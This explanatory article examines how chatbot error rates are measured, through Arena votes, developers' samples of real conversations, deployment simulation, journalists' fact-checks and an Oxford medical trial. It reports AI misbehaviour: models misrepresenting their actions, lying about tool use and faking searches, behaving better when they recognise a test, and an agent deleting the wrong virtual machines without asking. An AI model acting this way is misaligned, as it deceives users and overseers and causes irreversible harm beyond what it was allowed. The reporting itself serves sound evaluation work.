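The tenth model had 1501 points, 26 fewer than the first, so the first would beat it about 54% of the time. Even a very large number of votes leaves some doubt about the order. In early August, 凤凰网 listed a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with 67,203 votes and a margin of error of ±4 points, which is larger than the gap between many adjacent models on the list.

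Votes for different generations of one company's models give some indirect evidence on whether people can tell recent models apart. 凤凰网 reported that in the week before the one in the table, five Anthropic models in the top eight were within six points of each other, including Claude Opus 4.7, from April, and the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. With a six-point gap, the higher-rated model wins about 51% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index and is more than six months newer than Claude Opus 4.6, but the two are level on Arena.

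Votes can split evenly even when voters can tell two models apart, since they may notice clear differences in style but disagree about which they prefer. The newer model may also be much better on hard requests that few voters make. If two models do equally well on 90% of prompts and the better one wins every vote on the other 10%, it wins 55% overall, a lead of only about 35 Elo points. A developer whose prompts come mostly from that 10% would find the difference very large.

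### The Leaderboard Illusion and LMArena's reply

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Chatbot Arena of favouring large companies. They examined data on 2 million matches and 243 models, and found that some developers had tested many private versions of a model and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

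Choosing the version with the highest score partly rewards luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. In another trial, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The researchers also simulated the effect of private testing, but their paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

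LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argued that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It added that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, that LMArena's policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could use it.

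LMArena is right that the 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary chance variation, since each score has a margin of about 20 points. But chance variation lets developers raise their score by submitting many versions and keeping the best. Even the 11-point gain that LMArena estimates would have moved the tenth model up to fourth place in November 2026, at least until enough new votes arrived. New votes would not remove the advantage of picking the version that Arena's voters like best, and that version may not be the best one for other users.

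Large developers also receive more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received less than 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. This suggests that a model can learn to suit Arena's prompts without getting much better elsewhere. It doesn't show how many points a developer could gain on the real leaderboard because, as LMArena objected, ArenaHard has only 500 items and uses a model grader instead of human voters.

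### Style and length

A vote records which reply someone liked better, and a reply can win on style alone. Itzhak and colleagues compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, on short programming tasks. If only one model's code worked, that model won automatically. Otherwise, model graders chose the better reply from the point of view of a particular kind of user. GPT-5.1 won 3% of the comparisons for a beginner and 91% for an advanced developer. It tended to give concise solutions, while the smaller model explained its code at length.

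The beginner's preference reversed when the researchers rewrote the tasks to include who was asking and what kind of help they wanted. GPT-5.1 then won 77% of the comparisons. Rewording the tasks without adding these details changed little. In a small check, six graduate students agreed with the model graders 89% of the time on the original tasks, but the results for the rewritten tasks were inconclusive. The preference for longer explanations is therefore better supported than the reversal.

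These graders were not Arena's voters, so the size of the effect on Arena's ratings is uncertain. If Arena's voters also favour longer replies, a model could gain points by writing more, even if its error rate per reply went up.

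## Samples of real conversations taken by developers

The company that runs a chatbot can see the ordinary replies that nobody posts as screenshots or votes on. It can pick real conversations at random and count how many go wrong. Each type of request makes up about the same share of the sample as of actual use, so the result is closer to an everyday error rate than an exam score is.

### From a random draw to a rate

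After sampling the conversations, the developer uses software to remove names, account details and other identifying information. Some studies use the replies that users received. In others, a newer model writes a new reply to the same conversation, so the developer can test a model before releasing it. A model grader labels each reply, and people check some of the labels. The developer then reports what share of the replies, or of the claims in them, failed.

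OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety report, describes how the company measured factual errors in replies to prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. A grader with web access extracted the factual claims from each reply and looked for major and minor errors. People who independently assessed the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed.

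The 75% agreement rate between people and the grader is hard to interpret. The grader found errors in only 4.5% of the best model's claims. If people had checked a random sample of those claims and found a similar share wrong, a grader that approved every claim would have agreed with them about 95% of the time. Either the checked claims were unusually doubtful, or people and the grader often disagreed about ordinary ones. The agreement rate also doesn't separate missed errors, which lower the reported error rate, from false alarms, which raise it.

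### ChatGPT's factual errors in August and December 2025

OpenAI published its first chart of these rates in August 2025 and added newer models that December in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its report on GPT-5.2. The December values in the table come from Lyubimova, who summarised that report's charts for the website AIgazine. The claims column counts both minor and major errors, while the replies column counts only replies with at least one major error.

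| Published | Model | Claims with an error | Replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| August 2025 | o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

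In the August results, the share of replies with a major error fell from about one in five for o3 and GPT-4o to one in 21 for gpt-5-thinking. But ChatGPT sent most questions to the faster gpt-5-main, so that model's error rate of 11.6% was probably closer to what a typical user saw.

The share of faulty replies would be higher if minor errors were counted too. At about 7.5 claims per reply, about 29% of gpt-5-thinking's replies would contain at least one error if its errors were independent, and fewer would if they clustered.

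The August and December figures aren't comparable. GPT-5 Thinking appears in both sets, and its error rate per claim fell to a quarter of the August figure while its rate of replies with a major error rose by half. A real change in the model would probably have moved both rates in the same direction, so the prompts, the grader or the definition of an error probably changed. Comparisons within a single month are safer. In December, GPT-5.2 Thinking had about a fifth fewer replies with major errors than GPT-5 Thinking, and GPT-5.1 Thinking had more than either.

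OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that 93.9% of ChatGPT answers had no errors with web search, compared with 88.0% without it. Errors therefore appeared in 6.1% of answers with search, about half the 12.0% without it. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, the error rates were 8.8% and 12.7%, so the newer model improved much more with search than without.

OpenAI ran these tests at maximum reasoning effort, which most people don't use. When it updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, it ran the safety tests at the lowest setting to reflect the vast majority of usage. If factual accuracy falls at lower effort, the December figures understate how many errors most users encountered.

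### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI's later *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) give factuality results only for conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model. The report on GPT-6 Astra also includes this kind of test. Because users picked out these conversations for their errors, the results can't extend the series in the table.

The results still show why claims and replies need separate error rates. On the flagged conversations, OpenAI found GPT-5.5's claims 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per reply. If the 23% is a drop in the error rate per claim, about a quarter more claims per reply would cancel nearly all of the gain. Users who need the whole reply to be right would hardly benefit from the new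 model, though it would help those checking one particular fact.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI counted replies with any factual error and, separately, replies that repeated the error the user had flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 overall, but repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. A new model can repeat fewer flagged errors simply because it makes different mistakes from the old one. Suppose two models each always fail on a particular 5% of prompts, but not the same 5%. On prompts that the old model failed, it would fail again every time and the new one perhaps 5% of the time, although users would find the two equally reliable.

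Relative improvements on flagged conversations can look larger than those in ordinary use. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a catalogue of public claims, records that OpenAI reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims from GPT-5.5 Instant than from an older model on flagged conversations, and 52.5% fewer on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. Converting either percentage into an error rate requires the older model's rate, and neither set of prompts is a random sample.

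### How grader mistakes distort rare rates

A model grader can miss a faulty reply or flag a sound one. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty replies it catches, and its specificity is the share of sound replies it passes. If a share *p* of all replies is faulty, then

measured rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 1% of replies are faulty, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. Out of 10,000 replies, it flags 90 of the 100 faulty ones and 297 of the 9,900 sound ones. The measured rate is 3.9%, almost four times the true rate, and more than three-quarters of the flagged replies are sound.

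The same grader would be accurate enough for a much worse model. If 20% of replies were faulty, the measured rate would be 20.4%. As models improve, false alarms make up more of the measured rate, and a faultless model would still appear to fail 3% of the time. Improvements also look smaller than they are. If the true rate halved from 1% to 0.5%, the measured rate would fall only from 3.9% to 3.4%.

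Rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

p = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This correction works only if the developer knows the specificity precisely. A measured rate of 3.9% implies a true rate of 1% if the specificity is 97%, but about 2.1% if it is 98% and 0.4% if it is 96.5%. People would need to check about 4,500 sound replies to measure the specificity to within half a percentage point.

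OpenAI's measurements of deception have this problem. A reply counts as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for example by describing a search it never ran. In the GPT-5 report, OpenAI used a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. The monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's in a representative set of conversations. On a separate internal dataset, it caught 84% of deceptive replies, and 81% of the replies it flagged were deceptive.

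If both percentages also held for real traffic, the true rate for gpt-5-thinking would be 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84, or about 2.0%. But the 81% depends on how common deception was in the test set. If half of that set was deceptive, the monitor wrongly flagged about a fifth of the non-deceptive replies. In real traffic it flagged only 2.1% of all replies, so it must have wrongly flagged a much smaller share there. Without the 81%, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 2.5%, so checking flagged replies from ordinary conversations would be more informative than the internal dataset.

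### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Samples of past conversations come from models that people already use. In 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether such samples could predict how often an unreleased model would misbehave (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

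Their method, deployment simulation, starts with a random sample of user messages sent to the current model. The researchers delete everything after that message in each conversation, and the new model writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers add any it finds to the list of categories. A grader for each category counts how often it occurs, and the resulting rates are the forecast. After the release, the researchers use the same graders to label real conversations with the new model and check the forecast.

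They tracked 20 categories. Eleven were types of content that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment, and nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output. None covered ordinary factual mistakes. The nearest category, fabricated facts, includes only cases where the model's reasoning indicates that the information isn't true. It occurred in 0.32% of GPT-5.4's replies, whereas 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's replies had a major factual error. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that for most factual errors, the model's reasoning doesn't indicate that the information is wrong.

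The simulated conversations closely resembled real ones. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It classified at least 98.9% of the items in each group of traditional tests that way, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. The resemblance matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a user.

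### Twelve of thirteen large changes

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts from their simulation with those from OpenAI's challenging prompts, which were picked because earlier models had handled them badly. Both methods covered nine categories of disallowed content over three model updates, making 27 cases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

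Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so that test was saturated and couldn't predict a change in either direction. For the other ten large changes, the simulation was right in nine cases and the challenging prompts in seven. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16. The simulation probably predicts direction better, but how much better is uncertain. Nine of the 13 large changes had already happened when the researchers ran the simulations, so only the four for GPT-5.4 test forecasts that the researchers had fixed before looking at the outcomes.

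The simulated rates were also fairly close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs ten times in 100,000 messages, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7.

### Where the forecasts failed

A much simpler forecast is that each rate will be the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation came closer than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the scoring rule that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. These are four of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

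| Behaviour | Previous model's real rate | Simulated forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it predicted a large fall in fabricated facts, which rose instead. These two results nearly cancelled in the overall score. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, while using the previous model's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of about three.

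Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently. To separate the effect of these differences from changes in what users asked, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations and compared the resulting rates with its real ones. If the simulation had reproduced the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Better engineering could therefore remove many of the largest errors.

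They also point out that the simulation's forecast was closer than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only cases where a forecast of no change was bound to do badly. A developer can't know before a release which categories will change that much. In the other nine categories, the simulation was closer in only three.

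The overall result is more credible because the researchers disclosed changes that weakened their case. They registered their forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts before looking at the real rates. They later found that they had entered the previous model's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The mistake made the simpler forecast look worse, and correcting it removed the simulation's apparent advantage.

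### Challenging prompts and ordinary traffic

A model can fail at very different rates on challenging prompts and in ordinary traffic. Williams and colleagues report both rates for GPT-5.4. The last column shows the first rate divided by the second.

| Category | Failures on challenging prompts | Violations per 100,000 real replies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
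| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |

No single factor would convert the challenging-prompt results into everyday rates. The model failed prompts about graphic violence more than twice as often as those about sexual content, but in real use, violations involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving graphic violence. GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt about non-violent wrongdoing but still produced violations in that category in ordinary conversations. OpenAI nevertheless uses a fixed factor for another test in the GPT-5.2 report. It divides the result of a gender-bias test by ten because it chose prompts that it considered about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic.

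In the GPT-5.6 report, OpenAI tests for disallowed content with both challenging prompts and simulation. It uses the simulation to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would violate the harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns. The grader has to be extremely accurate to measure rates this low, because wrongly flagging one in every 10,000 acceptable replies would add about 10 false violations per 100,000 turns, more than the whole forecast.

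Three months earlier, OpenAI had forecast a harassment rate of about 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5. Most of the fall to 8.6 must come from changes in the measurement rather than the model. When OpenAI simulated both models with its updated method, it found significant changes only in sexual content, which rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and in unsafe mental health replies, which fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Even these two changes are tentative, because OpenAI used a threshold that would produce about one false positive in every ten comparisons and didn't correct for the number of categories.

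Those changes also kept OpenAI from checking its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real traffic. OpenAI did replay GPT-5.5's conversations and found a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for deception and similar behaviour. This test measures how well the simulation reproduces a known model, so it doesn't show how accurately the simulation predicts a new model's behaviour.

Challenging prompts can still predict relative changes well. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI tested for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, on a fixed set of messages likely to provoke it. The sycophancy score for gpt-5-main was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early trials with real users, the rate of sycophancy in a random sample of replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones.

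In other tests, a newer model did better in ordinary traffic but worse on difficult cases. OpenAI found deception in 7.7% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's replies in real traffic and 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's. But when questions referred to a missing image and demanded an answer in a strict format, GPT-5.2 Thinking made something up 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Both results can be right if people seldom send such questions, though the few who do would find the newer model much less reliable.

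OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra replies more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests drawn from production. The comparison covers only difficult requests, so it doesn't indicate how often an ordinary user would get an unsafe reply from either model.

### A test with public conversations

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to ChatGPT models if they agreed to share their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the graders' results with rates from real traffic.

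The WildChat estimates were within about threefold of the real rates on average, and 95% were within about elevenfold. That is accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but too imprecise for most comparisons between successive models. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their estimates from recent private conversations had an average error of 1.75-fold, compared with 2.44-fold for WildChat.

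Sheahan and Carroll put WildChat's errors on six agentic categories, such as falsely claiming to have completed a task, at about 37 times its errors on the other categories. That multiple is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. They probably averaged the errors differently, in a way that let a few extreme ones dominate. Larger errors on the agentic categories still make sense, because WildChat has few long tasks with tools. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

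The conversations are also limited evidence of current use, because they are old and people now give models different work. The same is true of Potts and Sudhof's results for newer models, which also came from messages sent in 2023 and 2024.

Companies can't share their users' conversations with one another, but a public dataset allows comparisons between their models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 prompts from the public WildChat dataset and had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag any reply with behaviour it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-risk scenarios, and the two methods gave the same order for 53 of the 55 possible pairs. But an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the test with o3 as the grader gave almost the same ranking, which only partly addresses this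 concern because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Agents that can't safely repeat their work

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and each depends on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model repeat the work on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A detector was given a real session and its simulated version and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the detector was wrong 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services, the detector was wrong 49.5% of the time, about the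 same as guessing.

OpenAI uses simulations like these to estimate how often agents do serious damage. In the GPT-5.5 report, OpenAI found actions at its second-highest severity level in 0.01% of cases for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking. At that rate, someone who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would see one such action about every 500 days, and a company with 1,000 such people would see about two a day.

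GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, though OpenAI describes the absolute rate as low. In one case, a user asked the model to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model couldn't find them, so it deleted work on three others without asking. OpenAI's staff may give agents harder tasks and wider access than most customers do, so these rates might not apply elsewhere.

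### Whose conversations are missing

Williams and colleagues sampled conversations at random, but only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, business accounts on the Enterprise plan, the coding tool Codex, and software that connects to the models directly. For technical reasons, they also left out conversations with attached files. The rates therefore don't cover conversations where someone uploads a contract or photograph. In Humanity's First Exam, models made more mistakes on prompts with pictures.

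Even a modest excluded group can change the overall failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 4% of the requests in the sample and 12% of those outside it. If the excluded requests make up a fifth of all requests, the real failure rate is 5.6%. A larger sample collected the same way wouldn't correct this, because it would leave out the same kinds of conversation.

Larger samples help with rare failures. By the rule of three, a sample of 100,000 replies has a 95% chance of including a behaviour that occurs about three times in 100,000. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. With billions of messages a week, a failure rarer than that could still happen thousands of times. OpenAI still uses targeted tests for such cases.

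Williams and colleagues drew user messages at random, so someone who sends 200 messages has 100 times as much influence on the result as someone who sends two. This weighting is right for estimating the share of replies that fail, but not for estimating the share of people who encounter a failure. If heavy users learn to avoid requests the model handles badly, the failure rate per message could be lower than the rate a new user experiences.

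The developer also controls most of the process. OpenAI selects the conversations, writes the definitions, runs the graders and decides which results to publish, so mistakes can go unnoticed until the company finds them itself. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's published results on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, because it had set up the earlier runs incorrectly. Outsiders could rerun HealthBench because it is public, but they can't redraw a sample of private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that companies help build public datasets from users who consent, and check them against private traffic as they did with WildChat. Outsiders could then estimate failure rates themselves, though they would still depend on the companies to check the datasets.

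## Outside fact-checks, trials with users and surveys

People outside AI companies can ask a public chatbot questions and check its answers. They can also study what users do with those answers. Developers' error rates leave this out, so they don't count cases where a user comes away from a correct answer with a wrong belief.

### News answers marked by journalists

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked each assistant the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. The questions came from audiences' searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" From a longer list, the organisers kept the questions on which the most broadcasters had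 published something the assistants could use. They didn't consider difficulty or try to provoke mistakes.

271 journalists marked 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least a minor one. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

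Many of the factual errors were out-of-date answers. In late May, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was the Pope, although he had died in April. Copilot made the same mistake in an answer that also gave the date of his death.

Gemini's sourcing problems account for much of the 45%. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with an average of about 34% for the other three assistants. But the journalists found significant factual inaccuracies, excluding misquotations, in 14% of Gemini's answers, the lowest share of the four, and in 20% of ChatGPT's, the highest. Someone who wants a quick fact would therefore rank these assistants differently from someone who wants to follow the links.

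The prompts may have raised the sourcing figure. Each began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, a request few users would make. The journalists didn't penalise assistants for using other sources, but the request may have led some assistants to credit a broadcaster with claims it never made. Broadcasters also compete with these assistants for an audience, so their journalists may have applied a stricter standard than most readers would. Their project teams checked the evidence for every significant issue, which guards against careless marking but not against a strict standard.

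The choice of questions mattered even more. Significant issues other than sourcing appeared in 9% of answers about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup and 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. With more questions like the first, the same assistants would have had a much lower overall rate of significant issues.

In a smaller BBC test in December 2024, 51% of answers had a significant issue, compared with 37% of the BBC's answers in the new round. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, but that drop could be chance, given that the first round had 362 answers and the second had 237. The first round also used paid versions of three of the assistants, which probably made the second look worse, but the second had fewer questions about breaking news, which probably made it look better.

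The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025). When the EBU called for rules on AI and news in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures. During the test, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o and Gemini's was 2.5 Flash. The 45% figure therefore describes the free chatbots of mid-2025, several generations ago.

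### How the definition of a failure moves the rate

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a newer check with more questions, in which experts judged 12,542 answers from four chatbots to 3,136 prompts about politics, the economy, health and other subjects. They found 90% of answers about the US midterm elections flawed, meaning that they contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards a party or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. More than half of the election answers therefore counted as flawed without containing a factual error.

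The table compares the broad and narrow definitions for these two checks and for the startup Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews.

| Check | Questions | Broad definition of failure | Rate | Narrow definition | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC, 2025 | 30 questions from audience searches | Any significant issue | 45% | Significant inaccuracy or misquotation | 20% |
| Forum AI, 2026 | Election questions only | Factual error, partisan lean or state-controlled source | 90% | Factual error | nearly 36% |
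| Oumi, 2026 | Short factual questions | Wrong answer, or any claim without support in the cited sources | 61% | Wrong answer | 9% |

Outsiders and developers can report similar error rates when both count only serious factual errors. OpenAI found a major factual error in 20.6% of GPT-4o's replies in real traffic, and the broadcasters' journalists found significant inaccuracies in 20% of ChatGPT's answers when GPT-4o was its default model. The match is partly luck, because news questions are not typical ChatGPT requests and the two groups defined a serious error differently. Still, it suggests that the journalists' 45% is so much higher than OpenAI's figure mainly because they counted more kinds of failure.

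OpenAI's later figures are lower partly because they come from newer models at maximum reasoning effort, whereas the broadcasters used free versions with default settings. Outside testers also tend to pick subjects where mistakes matter or facts change quickly. The everyday error rate is an average across all kinds of requests, weighted by how common each kind is, and an outside test can supply the failure rate for only one kind. If news made up 3% of someone's requests and 20% of the answers misled, news would add 0.6 errors per hundred requests.

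### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google shows above many search results. Oumi tested them at the request of the New York Times, using 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. Oumi's software ran each search and saved an image of the overview and the passages the overview cited. Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether the overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited passages supported each sentence.

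Search Engine Land reports that Overviews answered 85% of the questions correctly in October 2025, using Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, using Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that readers couldn't verify from the linked sources rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder. Combining these figures gives a fall from about 54% to 40% in the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported. Oumi puts the later share at 39%.

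Oumi calls the unsupported claims hallucinations, but a claim can lack support in the cited passage and still be true. It may come from another part of the page or from a source that Google didn't list, and Oumi couldn't see what text Google had given the model. The 61% in the table therefore measures how often a reader couldn't confirm everything in an overview. The figure also depends on HallOumi++, a product of the company that ran the test, and Oumi describes a hand check of HallOumi's judgments on only 25 accurate overviews.

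Google said the study had "serious holes". Its spokesperson objected that SimpleQA's questions are unlike what people search for and that some of its answer keys are wrong. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on Google's corrected version. That largely answers the objection about wrong keys, but not the one about how people search.

Search Engine Land combines the 9% error rate with Google's 5 trillion searches a year and concludes that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. Multiplying the two gives about 51 million an hour, which assumes that every search produces an overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. If overviews appeared on a fifth of searches and 2% of them were wrong (both figures are invented), about 2.3 million overviews an hour would be wrong. But 9% could also understate the share of overviews that contain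 an error, because the judge checked only the answer to the question and ignored mistakes in any added facts.

### Answers that go out of date

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks to test whether their answers changed. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive subjects. But some answers gave old figures as current or presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases, a model's answer to the same question changed materially over the ten weeks.

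The consumer group Which? found similar faults when it asked chatbots about money. Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT sent people with lost pensions to a service that no longer exists. Gemini scored highest for accuracy, at 67%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity scored lowest, at 58%. These are aggregate scores and may not equal the share of correct answers.

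A benchmark with a fixed answer key can hide this kind of failure. If its designers wrote the key before the tax rates changed, a model gets the mark for giving the old rate, not the current one.

### From 95% to about a third

A trial led from the University of Oxford measured how much of a model's knowledge users get from it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about someone falling ill at home. Participants chose among five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, often the National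 Health Service's.

Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one listed condition. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models were correct 94.9% of the time, but people using the same models were correct less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times those of the model users, so a little under half of its answers were correct.

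The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, so about 26 points of the loss came from users never seeing a correct suggestion. At least another 34 points came from users leaving a correct suggestion out of their final answer.

| Group | Relevant condition named by the model alone | Relevant condition named in the conversation | Relevant conditions per final answer (95% interval) |
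|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55–0.67 |

Command R+ did worst on its own and best in conversation, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions. The differences between the models in conversation are within the margins of error, but there is no evidence in the table that models that scored better on their own helped people more.

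Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen conversations to find out why the models missed conditions when talking with users. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and in seven of those the user added symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that about half of the mistakes appeared to be user error. That figure probably comes from the same 16 conversations, but the 30 were drawn from all conversations, not only those that went wrong. In the newspaper's example, someone mentioned severe stomach pains without saying where they were or how often they came, and the model suggested indigestion instead of gallstones.

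The models made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The scoring probably exaggerated the loss somewhat. It did not penalize wrong conditions, so a longer list was more likely to include a right one, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models gave longer lists when tested alone, part of their advantage came from length. The loss was smaller for choosing what to do, which matters more to a patient. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time. Their users did so at most 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

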